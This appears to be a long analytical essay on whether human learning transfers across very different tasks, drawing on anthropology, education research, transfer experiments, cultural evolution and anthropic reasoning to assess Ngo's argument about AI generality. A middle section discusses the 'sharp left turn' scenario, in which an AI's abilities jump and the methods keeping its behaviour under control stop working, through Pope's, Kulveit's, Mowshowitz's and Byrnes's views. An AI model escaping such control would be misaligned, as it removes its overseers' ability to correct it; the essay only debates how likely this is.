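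It is hard to separate skill from strength in these figures. ASU News' *Measuring a lifespan of learning* (2020) mentions earlier research in which hunters' output peaked almost 20 years after their strength, which suggests that knowledge matters a great deal. However, Koster and colleagues place the average peak near the age at which strength and ecological knowledge both level off, and most of their data sets include hunters' ages but not their strength or knowledge. More than 14,000 of the records come from one people, the Aché of Paraguay. Although this is the largest collection of hunting data, it contains very little information about childhood. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* points out that only 7% of the observations involve people under 20, and only 0.2% involve children under 10.

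If Kaplan is right, a forager child spends years practising something close to adult work, so this upbringing resembles the task-based approach to training AI. If Gopnik is right, childhood evolved to prepare people for tasks that nobody could predict, including office work. Both could be partly right, since a child can explore widely and still learn to hunt. But neither account implies that an 18-year-old is ready for a skilled modern job.

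### How much training does a chief executive need?

Ngo wrote that some people become good chief executives "with little further training", which he later took to mean weeks or months. But the head of a large American company has usually spent 12 years at school and about four at university, often followed by a business degree. He or she typically gets the top job at around 50 or later, after 25 or more years of work. Much of that time went on tasks that are also part of a chief executive's job, such as hiring, budgeting, negotiating, and running first a team and then a division.

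Whether the phrase is accurate depends on when we start counting the further training. New chief executives may well need only months of it after their appointment, but by then they have practised most of the job on a smaller scale, so moving into the role is near transfer. If we count from the end of childhood, the further training lasts decades, and the third step of Ngo's argument, that almost all the learning took place on tasks unlike the work, is false for most chief executives. It is also false for surgeons, who in the United States spend four years at medical school and at least five more training in hospitals, where they operate under supervision.

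Management experience also seems to carry over best to similar companies. In 2006 Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied 20 executives who had left General Electric to run other companies. Shareholders did well when the new company needed the kind of strategy the executive already knew, and badly when it didn't. But in 2015 Monika Hamori and Burak Koyuncu found that large American companies performed worse under chief executives who had already held the post elsewhere than under first-timers. Boards may hire experienced chief executives for harder situations, which could explain some of the difference.

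Company founders are the best examples in support of Ngo's view, because some with no earlier management experience have gone on to run very large businesses. But most start with a handful of employees and learn as the company grows, so they too have had years of practice by the time the job is large.

The 25 years before appointment are better seen as an upper limit on the training the job requires, because there are many more ambitious managers than top posts and some of that time is spent waiting. Even so, a typical chief executive's career is weak evidence that anyone can go straight from unrelated tasks to running a company, and better evidence that people can work their way up through related jobs. An AI system that copied that path would need to learn from years of junior work.

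### Schooling and intelligence scores

School is the longest formal training most people receive, and little of it is for a particular job. If it raises general intelligence, that would support the idea that learning in one setting prepares people for very different ones. People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but people who score higher also stay in school longer. Researchers therefore look for situations in which something other than ability determined how much schooling people got.

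In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, it covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants, and found gains of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points per extra year of education. About two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average on this scale. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the average result for each of the three research designs:

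- Children born just before a school's cut-off date start a year earlier than children born just after it. The extra year raised scores by 5.23 points.
- Some governments have made pupils stay in school longer. Each extra year raised scores by 2.06 points.
- Other studies compare people who had the same score on an earlier test but then spent different lengths of time in education. An extra year of higher education went with a gain of 1.20 points.

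Norway provides a large example of the second design. Between 1955 and 1972 it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Using army test results for over 100,000 men aged 19, researchers estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points. The third design is the weakest because intelligence tests measure ability imperfectly. Among people with the same earlier score, those who go on to university may already be slightly more able than the others. Allowing for this reduces the estimated effect of higher education.

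Higher scores may only reflect improvement at particular things that the tests include, such as vocabulary, rather than greater general ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly teach specific knowledge and procedures, although they may also make heavier demands on memory and reasoning than work or unemployment would. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined Scots who took tests at age 11 and again at about 70. In the statistical model that fitted best, education improved particular skills directly, rather than by raising general ability.

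Whether educated people learn new tasks faster is more relevant to Ngo's argument. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* examined this among subscribers to an online programme of mental exercises. Those with more education started with clearly higher scores but improved only slightly more over 100 days of practice. People chose how long to stay in education and whether to subscribe, so the results can't establish cause and effect. Still, they give little reason to think that extra years of education greatly increase the speed of learning in general. School probably helps people at work mostly by teaching things that many jobs require, such as reading and arithmetic.

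### Practising one skill and testing another

Teachers once justified Latin lessons by claiming that they strengthened the whole mind. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested a similar idea about attention. In one experiment, a subject spent about 250 minutes marking the verbs on pages of English text. The subject's time fell by 30% and the number of errors halved. But on a test of marking other parts of speech, the time fell by only about 3%, and the errors rose from 15 to 50. The 3% gain is no sign of transfer, because eight people who had not practised were 5% to 14% faster when they took three of the tests a second time, although they missed more words.

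Other results were more encouraging. After 90 minutes of practice with verbs, a different subject made 4 errors on other parts of speech, down from 15. In the first paper of the series, Woodworth and Thorndike concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks have identical elements. For example, someone who has practised finding words with both *e* and *s* has already learned to look for *e*, which helps when the task changes to finding words with *e* and *r*. The paper had six subjects, and Woodworth and Thorndike later described their experiments as rough.

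They also noted that they had measured performance on only a single test after training, so they could not rule out that practice at one task helps people *improve* faster at another. In the terms used here, they measured first-attempt transfer and not practice savings. Most later experiments have done the same.

Chess, music and memory training allow larger tests, and from 2016 onwards Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies of all three in a series of meta-analyses. Chess lessons appeared to improve children's schoolwork, especially in mathematics. But most of the studies compared pupils who were taught chess with pupils who had only their normal lessons. Any new activity may help children do better, because it excites them or because their teachers expect more. In studies that controlled for this by giving the comparison group another new activity, chess, music and memory training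 had almost no benefit for unrelated skills. Memory training did improve performance on similar memory tasks (near transfer).

Some researchers still report wider benefits. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* describes uneven gains in mathematics. However, even near transfer can fail. In *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency*, pupils who were weak at arithmetic learned better strategies for addition, but this did not make them more fluent at subtraction.

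### Noticing that an old solution applies

In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used a medical puzzle to test abstraction, the skill Ngo gives the most weight. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

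Only 8% of students found this solution without help. Others first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads to it would explode if a large force passed over them, so the general sent small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. When the experimenters suggested that the story might help, 76% of these students found at least part of the solution.

In another experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones for what they believed was a memory test. They then tried the medical puzzle. Of the 12 students who got a hint that one of the stories might be useful, 11 solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 found even part of the solution, and 2 of those 3 said they had not thought of using the stories. These groups were small, but other studies found a similar pattern. Pedone (2001) reports that typically about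 10% of people solve the puzzle without a story, 30% after reading one, and a further 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint makes a significant difference.

The students who needed a hint had the right knowledge and could use it, but they didn't notice that it applied. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use one example to solve another. Unprompted transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look different on the surface. People starting an unfamiliar job are often in this position, but they usually have colleagues who can supply the hint.

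Applying the old solution from the story about the general led students to one good answer, but it also seems to have kept them from thinking of others. Among students who had not read a story, 28% suggested treating or shielding the healthy tissue in some way, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the general.

### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Many children in Indian cities sell goods in markets and also go to school, so they practise arithmetic in both places. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, sent researchers disguised as customers to buy from 201 of these children in Kolkata. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out prices of 16 and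 21 rupees, add them, and give 163 rupees in change. In each of three sales, at least 95% of the children were right by their second attempt, and most of them did the sums in their heads. But only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a written school test, and only 3% could do a similar division when they heard the question instead of reading it.

Among 400 working children in Delhi, accuracy on imaginary sales fell as the sales became less like the children's own. They got 96% right with their own goods at the usual price, 88% with a new price, 69% when they had to add a second item, and 61% with two items priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. Only 15% of the children could do the written division.

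Children who only went to school had the opposite difficulty. Of 200 in Delhi, 56% could do the written division. In a pretend market, only about 60% could work out what a customer owed, even with pen and paper and no time limit. In a later study with a time limit and no paper, only 10% of such children gave the right change. The researchers also set a word problem about a boy who goes shopping with 200 rupees, hoping it would be equally familiar to both groups. On the first attempt, 36% of the working children solved it, compared with 1% of those who only went to school.

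Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Rewards for correct answers made no clear difference. Encouragement reduced the working children's stress but did not improve their arithmetic. Hints had helped people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, but the working children did no better when researchers suggested thinking of an abstract sum in a familiar setting or rounding the numbers. Their problem was therefore more than failing to notice that they already had a suitable method.

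The researchers could not assign children to markets or schools at random, and those who didn't work were on average a full grade ahead, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the two groups comes from market work. But neither problem explains why the same child could add up a complicated sale and then fail at simpler arithmetic.

The study also gives some evidence on whether practice at one skill makes a related one faster to learn. Most of the working children had been at school for years, but they were no better at division than other pupils. In Kolkata, 32% of them could divide, compared with 29% of fifth-grade pupils in rural West Bengal. In Delhi, 15% could, compared with 18% in a survey of pupils there. If market experience made school arithmetic much easier to learn, the working children should have been ahead. The comparison is rough, since children who work may have less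 time to study, but it suggests that years of practice at one kind of arithmetic did little to help them learn another faster, at least with the teaching they received.

### Why people can still learn new jobs

Experiments on transfer measure the effect of one additional skill, such as chess or verb-marking. Everyone who takes part, including the comparison group, already has a language, some schooling and long experience of other people. Ngo's argument is about the value of this foundation, which the experiments don't measure. Their results are therefore compatible with the fact that people often change occupations.

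A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an adult without language, reading or arithmetic would need 20 years, or 240 months, to become a competent bookkeeper. An ordinary adult needs 12 months, and an ordinary adult who has also played chess for ten years needs 11.5. The practice savings from an ordinary upbringing are

(240 − 12) / 240 = 95%

while the savings that chess adds are

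(12 − 11.5) / 12 ≈ 4%

A study comparing chess players with other adults would measure only the 4% difference, and might be too small to detect it. Transfer from chess is very weak in this example, but both adults can learn bookkeeping within a year.

Testing only the first attempt at a new task can hide even very large practice savings. In experiments that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949, monkeys chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. Harlow gave them a few trials with each pair of objects before moving on to a new pair, and he used hundreds of pairs. On the first trial with a new pair, a monkey could only guess, so it was right about half the time however experienced it was. On the second trial, inexperienced monkeys did only slightly better than chance, but after about 300 pairs they chose correctly about 97% of the time, so a single trial was almost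 always enough for them to learn a new pair.

Harlow's problems were all very similar, so his monkeys showed near transfer. More general skills help a person starting a new job in a comparable way. Someone who has never kept accounts will do badly on a bookkeeping test on the first morning. But if they can read the manual, ask useful questions and understand corrections, they will improve much faster than someone who can't. Few experiments on transfer last long enough to detect this faster improvement.

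### Hours of practice and years of childhood

Defenders of the analogy can reply that laboratory training is much too short, because abilities that carry over to very different tasks might take years to develop. Thorndike and Woodworth reported practice times of about 17 to 250 minutes for single tasks, and Gick and Holyoak's students spent a few minutes on each story. A child is awake for roughly 90,000 hours before turning 18.

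This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but longer practice at a single task doesn't seem to be enough to make a skill carry over to other tasks. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised remembering strings of digits for over 230 hours. At first he could repeat about 7 digits after hearing them once, and by the end he could repeat 79. He was a runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, he could remember only about six. The Indian market children had also practised for much longer than any laboratory subject.

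Variety may matter more than time. Gick and Holyoak reported in 1983 that people were more likely to solve the medical puzzle if they had first compared two different stories with the same kind of solution. The comparison seems to help people separate the general idea from details about armies or fires. Even so, it is rare in such studies for more than about half of the participants to use the idea without a hint. Childhood contains far more variety than two stories, and its early years may be especially important. *Relating mathematical abilities to numerical skills and executive functions* notes that training in mental skills such as self-control has larger effects on mathematics in preschool children than in older ones, although some studies find no effect.

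No experiment can compare adults who learned things in childhood with adults who didn't. For language, the closest comparison comes from deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, because they have little access to any language in their early years. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi compared two groups of deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language at school age or later. One group had learned to speak before becoming deaf. The other had been deaf from birth and had learned very little language before they began to sign. The group that had learned to speak was much better at sign language, even though it uses the hands instead of the voice and has a different grammar. This is strong evidence that learning one language in early childhood can greatly reduce the practice needed to learn another later, but it doesn't show that the benefit extends beyond language.

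## Could culture, jobs made to fit people, or luck explain human success at modern work?

Earlier generations developed the languages, arithmetic, bookkeeping and most of the other things that prepare children for adult work. According to the fourth step of Ngo's argument, adults can do unfamiliar jobs well only by reusing skills and knowledge they already had. But they may also do well because other people had already solved most of the problem, or because employers and teachers adapted the work until ordinary people could learn it. Luck may matter too, since Ngo says people were fortunate that their skills were so general. If these factors explain much of human success, that success is weaker evidence that training on some tasks produces skills for very different ones.

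### What earlier generations worked out

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger while returning from northern Australia, in country where the Yandruwandha people knew how to find enough to eat. The Yandruwandha helped them and introduced them to flour made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate a lot of it, but probably skipped a preparation step that makes it safe. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, use the expedition to show how much people depend on cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent. Human brains and a European upbringing were not enough to keep Burke and Wills alive there.

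In *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2023) discusses the expedition alongside an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. People who live on it scrape and grate the root, wash the fibre to extract the starch, and leave the starch for a couple of days before cooking it. They don't know why this works. Sterelny adds that it is best if they realise they don't know, because someone who thought they understood the process might be tempted to change it and would probably make it less effective.

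Earlier generations solved the problem of cyanide, so a cook who follows this recipe is not applying a general skill to it. Much office work also consists of following methods that other people worked out. A new bookkeeper can use double-entry accounts without being able to invent them. When people do well at jobs with no ancestral counterpart, their success is partly due to these inherited methods.

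Sterelny thinks accounts of cultural evolution overemphasize recipes. Nobody can make a stone handaxe by following fixed instructions, because every stone has its own shape and breaks differently. He distinguishes recipes from skills, which let people handle cases outside their "training set". A skilled tracker, for example, can interpret combinations of animal tracks she has never seen before. This supports Ngo's view that people can handle new situations, but it is near transfer, because the tracker has already practised on many other tracks.

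Skills also depend on culture, because communities give learners materials, demonstrations and fairly safe chances to experiment. Even vocabulary helps, because a child who learns different names for two similar plants knows there is a difference to look for.

Culture can also produce far transfer in small steps. A community that has invented cord for snares can then use it to make nets, bows, bags and fitted clothes. Sterelny notes that people can put cultural inventions to new uses much more readily than evolution can reuse genetic changes. Over many generations, a community may come to solve problems very different from its original one, without any individual having to make a large leap.

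Culture can be only part of the explanation, because a learner has to be able to absorb it. Starting in 1947, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, but she learned to say only about four words. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that chimpanzees have some general intelligence but lack a range of small adaptations that would direct it towards economically valuable skills. Another researcher, commenting on a draft, pointed to humans' much richer cultural environment, including deliberate teaching. These explanations are compatible, since a readiness to learn from teachers could be one of the adaptations.

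### Pope's argument about learning and death

Culture is also central to a dispute about how suddenly AI will improve. Some writers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow across many fields and the methods that kept its behaviour under control stop working. They often cite human history as a precedent. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, but people then went from stone tools to spacecraft too quickly for much genetic change.

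Quintin Pope, who also wrote the response to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that this leap had a cause that is absent from AI development. Animals learn throughout their lives, but when they die, what they learned dies with them. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and natural selection changes those slowly. Learning within a lifetime is much faster. If a brain makes just two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the number of updates per generation is

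2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Natural selection makes roughly one update per generation. Human culture allowed some of what people learned to outlive them. Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn lasts, which still leaves more than 100,000 updates per generation. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. In his view, human brains had been improving smoothly all along, and progress sped up when people began to pass on learning that would otherwise have been lost when they died.

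These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a change in a gene pool, or what fraction of learning survives. If that fraction were one in a billion, culture would be about as fast as evolution. But Pope's main point depends only on a very large difference in speed between the two kinds of learning, which is hard to doubt.

Pope argues that AI training has no such loss to remove. To have the same loss, an AI developer would have to run a fast learner for billions of steps, delete it, make one small adjustment to its design, and start again. Instead, developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the model's parameters retain what it learns. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, which reduced the need for trial and error at full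 size. Researchers have also tried putting a fast learner inside a slower training process. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation for the inner learner, but a later study got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that learner.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards what the previous one learned. Pope argues that each leading model uses so much more computation than its predecessor that reusing the old learning would help only modestly. He still thinks AI could improve very fast, either by contributing to AI research or by seeking out its own training data, but he expects both to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did.

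Pope's argument is mainly about speed, but it also bears on transfer. He attributes the breadth of human ability to a long effort to widen the "training data" each generation receives, not to a small change in the brain that suddenly made people general. He therefore expects AI systems to have difficulty becoming competent in a new field without data from that field. If he is right, the data-poor jobs Ngo had in mind will remain difficult for AI until someone collects the data.

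Culture better explains how humanity's range of skills grew than how one person learns a job. A new chief executive learns from a few months of meetings and documents, which is very little data by machine learning standards. Culture determines what is available to learn, but we still need to explain why people can learn it from so little data.

### Replies to Pope

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts Pope's account of evolution. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including parental teaching, imitation, chemical signals, the environment in the womb, and changes to the landscape, such as beaver dams. Since so many species have evolved such channels, Kulveit would find it surprising if passing on more information had an enormous benefit that remained unused. He cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform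 it, and considers them a powerful system for imitation. They make up about 10% of the neurons in some areas of the monkey brain. However, their function is disputed, and monkeys imitate rather little.

Pope answered that these channels are already close to full. Each generation gets roughly the same amount from them, so they raise the level of ability without making it grow faster. For example, suppose that genes add *g* units of useful information per generation and the other channels always carry *c*. After *n* generations the total is

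gn + c

If culture lets each generation add a further *k* units to the stock, the total becomes

(g + k)n + c

When *k* is much larger than *g*, culture soon accounts for nearly all the growth. This is a good answer to the point about other channels, but it doesn't explain why the human channel kept expanding after the others had reached their limits.

Kulveit's broader objection is that nobody knows the reason for human success. Culture may have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and spread between brains, and this process may have led to the discovery of fire, trade and symbolic language. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that gives people a large advantage. People there might be able to pass on plenty of information for a very long time before somebody discovers the string, and then leap ahead. Kulveit thinks symbolic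 language could have been such a discovery. If so, human history is compatible with sudden progress in AI, though it doesn't show that such progress is likely.

If one discovery made people general, varied training might not be enough to produce transfer in a learner that lacked it. But if that discovery was language, AI systems already acquire it in pretraining and may not have to repeat the difficult part of human history.

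Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's conclusion is too strong. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would reasonably have thought sudden progress in AI less likely, so civilisation's rapid rise must count as some evidence for sudden progress in AI. This is correct as a point about probability, but the evidence may still be weak, especially if Pope has identified the right cause.

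Mowshowitz also thinks the two routes to fast progress that Pope accepts closely resemble culture. An AI that improves AI training is like people working out how to teach others, and an AI that produces training data is like a teacher preparing lessons. Pope had acknowledged the resemblance, but argued that neither route would suddenly produce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one. Mowshowitz replies that many copies of a human-level AI researcher, working at computer speed, might do that.

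Unlike Pope, Mowshowitz thinks that if people became general through repeated improvements in teaching and tools, this is a reason to expect AI systems to become more general too. People gained new abilities and used them to overcome the next obstacle. An AI system that followed this path would need a way to build on each success, but it would not need far transfer from a single round of training.

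In 2023, language models were weak at building on what they had learned. Kulveit pointed out that a user could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new conversation and find that the model no longer knew it. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Pope's article, noted that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero also kept improving as it trained, but Byrnes thought the best language models had no comparable way of learning on their own. What a model learns in context disappears when the conversation ends, somewhat as an animal's learning disappears at death. Developers can save some of it by training later models on records of the conversations. Pope's claim that AI has no such loss of learning to remove is therefore much more convincing for training than for use.

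Byrnes later wrote in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that people can judge whether ideas make sense in any field, even where answers can't be checked automatically. He expects a future advance to let AI systems teach themselves fields such as economics and philosophy in the same way. This ability would matter greatly in jobs like a chief executive's, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right.

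### Jobs that people can learn

Ngo's argument starts from the jobs that people do now, but these are not a random sample of all the work that might be valuable. Work that nobody could learn did not become an occupation, or employers divided it into parts that people could manage. Suppose there are 1,000 possible kinds of valuable work, and people can learn 100 of them. If the economy creates jobs only for those 100, people will be able to learn every existing job, even though they can learn only 10% of the possible kinds of valuable work.

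People have also changed the work itself to make it easier. Scripts have adapted to human vision, and positional numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its place, did something similar for arithmetic. To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, a child needs only four single-digit products:

47 × 6 = 282

47 × 30 = 1,410

282 + 1,410 = 1,692

A child who knows the 36 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and a few rules about zeros, ones, carrying and adding, can multiply numbers of any length. Writing down the intermediate results means the child has to remember very little at once. Roman numerals such as XLVII and XXXVI don't offer the same help, and Roman clerks generally used counting boards. Modern clerks don't need better brains, or more transfer from childhood learning, to find the work easier, because the notation brings the job closer to what people can naturally do.

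The division of labour further reduces how much each worker needs to know. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided pin-making into about 18 operations and made some 48,000 pins a day. He thought that an untrained man working alone could not make 20. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony applied the idea to producing enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and 60 to 80 others did the calculations, for which they needed to know only how to add and subtract.

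A modern company turns situations too complicated for any one person into decisions that one person can make. Accountants reduce thousands of transactions to a few pages for the chief executive, lawyers explain which options are legal, and managers deal with most problems before they reach the top. The chief executive still needs judgement, but a newcomer's rapid progress reflects how well this system works as well as the newcomer's earlier skills.

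An obvious reply is that AI systems inherit the same tools. Language models learn from text that includes positional numerals, textbooks, company reports and instruction manuals, and they can use calculators and accounting software. If these tools make a job possible for people, they may make it possible for models too.

This reply is strongest for knowledge that people have written down. According to Sterelny, experts can often explain and demonstrate what they do, but they rarely understand their own skills completely and are sometimes wrong about them. Text therefore records instructions better than skills, which people also learn by practising and being corrected. Tools that suit people also may not suit a machine. Many language models process text in chunks of several characters, which may not match the columns of a long number, so positional notation may help them less than it helps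 a child. Many office jobs rely on workers remembering what happened last month, so a system that can't learn continually may need elaborate notes to do work that an ordinary employee finds easy.

The way people adapt work also makes it harder to compare their abilities with those of AI. In *Abilities and skills*, an OECD chapter on such comparisons, Ackerman recommends testing knowledge and skills in particular fields instead of broad abilities such as intelligence. The difficulties he lists include people's use of tools and the different ways people and AI systems learn. An accountant's results with a spreadsheet depend partly on the spreadsheet, as do those of a model with access to one.

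Existing jobs are unrepresentative of all the work that might be useful. This may not matter for forecasting automation, because forecasters want to know about existing jobs. It matters more for the claim that human skills are general. People can do almost every job in the economy, but they built that economy for themselves, so this is a less demanding test than doing whatever work might be useful.

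### How lucky were people?

Ngo's word "fortunate" raises the question of how often a species with a history like ours would develop general skills. We know of only one species with such a history, our own, and it did develop them. But only a species with general skills could ask the question, so anyone who asks it will find that their own species developed them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this problem, which they call an observation selection effect. They assess the argument, made by the philosopher David Chalmers, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, that engineers can probably create human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, every civilisation that evolved would find that evolution had produced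 its ancestors.

A simpler example shows how much this matters. Suppose the ancestors of 10,000 lineages, spread over many planets, all faced tasks as varied as those of early humans. The "common" hypothesis is that general skills arise in half of the lineages (5,000). The "rare" hypothesis is that they arise in one in a thousand (10). Before considering any evidence, we give each a probability of 50%.

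If someone chooses a lineage by lottery and then discovers that it has general skills, the probability of the common hypothesis rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.001) ≈ 99.8%

But humans did not pick their own lineage at random, and philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class. If this class contains only beings with general skills, every member finds that its own lineage is general, whichever hypothesis is true. The observation therefore favours neither hypothesis, so the probability stays at 50%.

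Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is also evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers like us. If each general lineage has about the same number of observers, the common hypothesis implies 500 times as many, and its probability is again 99.8%.

| How we reason | Weight of "common" | Weight of "rare" | Probability of "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery chose the lineage | 0.5 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
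| Self-sampling assumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Self-indication assumption | 5,000 | 10 | 99.8% |

The 50% figure also depends on the number of lineages and the choice of reference class. If there were only 100 lineages, the rare hypothesis would give a chance of 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%, that any of them had general skills. Our existence would then be some evidence for the common hypothesis even under the self-sampling assumption, raising its probability to about 91%. If the reference class also included equally numerous observers in lineages without general skills, that probability would return to 99.8%.

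The self-indication assumption favours Ngo's argument, but it has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who holds it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times more probable. Anyone who holds the assumption and initially gives any positive probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that they exist. Without the assumption, we need evidence that is not distorted by the selection effect.

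### Evidence from other intelligent species

Shulman and Bostrom find some of this evidence in abilities that evolved outside the human line. Observers could evolve on a planet without clever octopuses, so the selection effect does not guarantee that they will find any. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food without being taught. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

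These cases suggest that once simple nervous systems exist, evolution can produce considerable intelligence without extraordinary luck. But Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution:

- An octopus or crow brain may work in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program does not develop into a general one.
- All these species inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems themselves may have been very unlikely to evolve.
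- The ancestor may have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a shared ancestor.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possible conclusions: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or octopus intelligence to human intelligence is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend. We can't tell from the animal evidence which is correct. The absence of other living species with human-level intelligence doesn't prove that the last step is hard, because the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user and have driven many other species to extinction.

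The timing of evolution is a further clue. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. One lock might take a million years to pick on average, but a successful burglar will have opened it in a fraction of an hour, like the other hard locks. Among successes, the hard steps therefore tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, with a similar gap after the last one.

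Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion. In the simplest version of the model, if intelligence required *n* very unlikely steps, the share of successful planets that would have finished as early as Earth did is about

(4.5 / 5.6)<sup>n</sup>

This is roughly 22% for seven steps, close to the 21% that the economist Robin Hanson calculated, and about 1% for 20 steps. So the evidence is consistent with a few very unlikely steps but not with hundreds. The model also implies that at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

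This makes a long series of lucky accidents in recent human evolution unlikely. But one improbable step would be enough to make general skills rare, so Ngo may be right that people were lucky. Under the self-sampling assumption, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record gives mixed and perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

AI researchers have an advantage here because they can observe failures. If only one training method in a thousand produced general skills, they would also see the 999 that didn't, as long as someone recorded them. Researchers can run thousands of small experiments, though not thousands of the largest training runs. Models that learn from human writing may also need less luck than evolution did, because that writing contains the accumulated knowledge of a species that already has general skills.

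## Which parts of AI training correspond to evolution and to a human lifetime?

The fifth step of Ngo's argument assumes that some part of AI training can do for a model what evolution and childhood did for people. Most language models go through pretraining and then reinforcement learning, and they can still learn in context when people use them. Researchers have matched these stages with human development in at least three ways, and the choice of match affects which facts about people count as evidence for the argument.

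### Three mappings

In the "evolution as training" mapping, the training algorithm adjusts a network as natural selection adjusted the brain, so the trained model is like a newborn's brain, ready to learn by itself. In "genome as code", engineers write a learning program, and the training run is like one person's lifetime. In "combined pretraining", a single stage of training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, and in-context learning or further training corresponds to adult learning.

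| Human development | Evolution as training | Genome as code | Combined pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training run | Engineers' design work | Part of pretraining |
| The genome | The trained parameters | The program code | No separate counterpart |
| Childhood | Use of the trained model | The training run | The rest of pretraining |
| Adult learning | Use of the trained model | More of the training run | In-context learning or further training |

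### Byrnes's case against evolution as training

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, illustrates the analogy with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm uses the screen image to choose moves, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. Evolution has the same two layers, since natural selection edits genomes and genomes build brains. Byrnes argues against inferring from this that developers will run an outer algorithm until it produces an inner one with general intelligence.

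Byrnes defines this expectation by three ingredients:

1. People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so the programmers may have no idea how the result learns.
3. The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, with the outer one switched off. People who hear a hard question don't have to wait for their descendants to evolve an answer.

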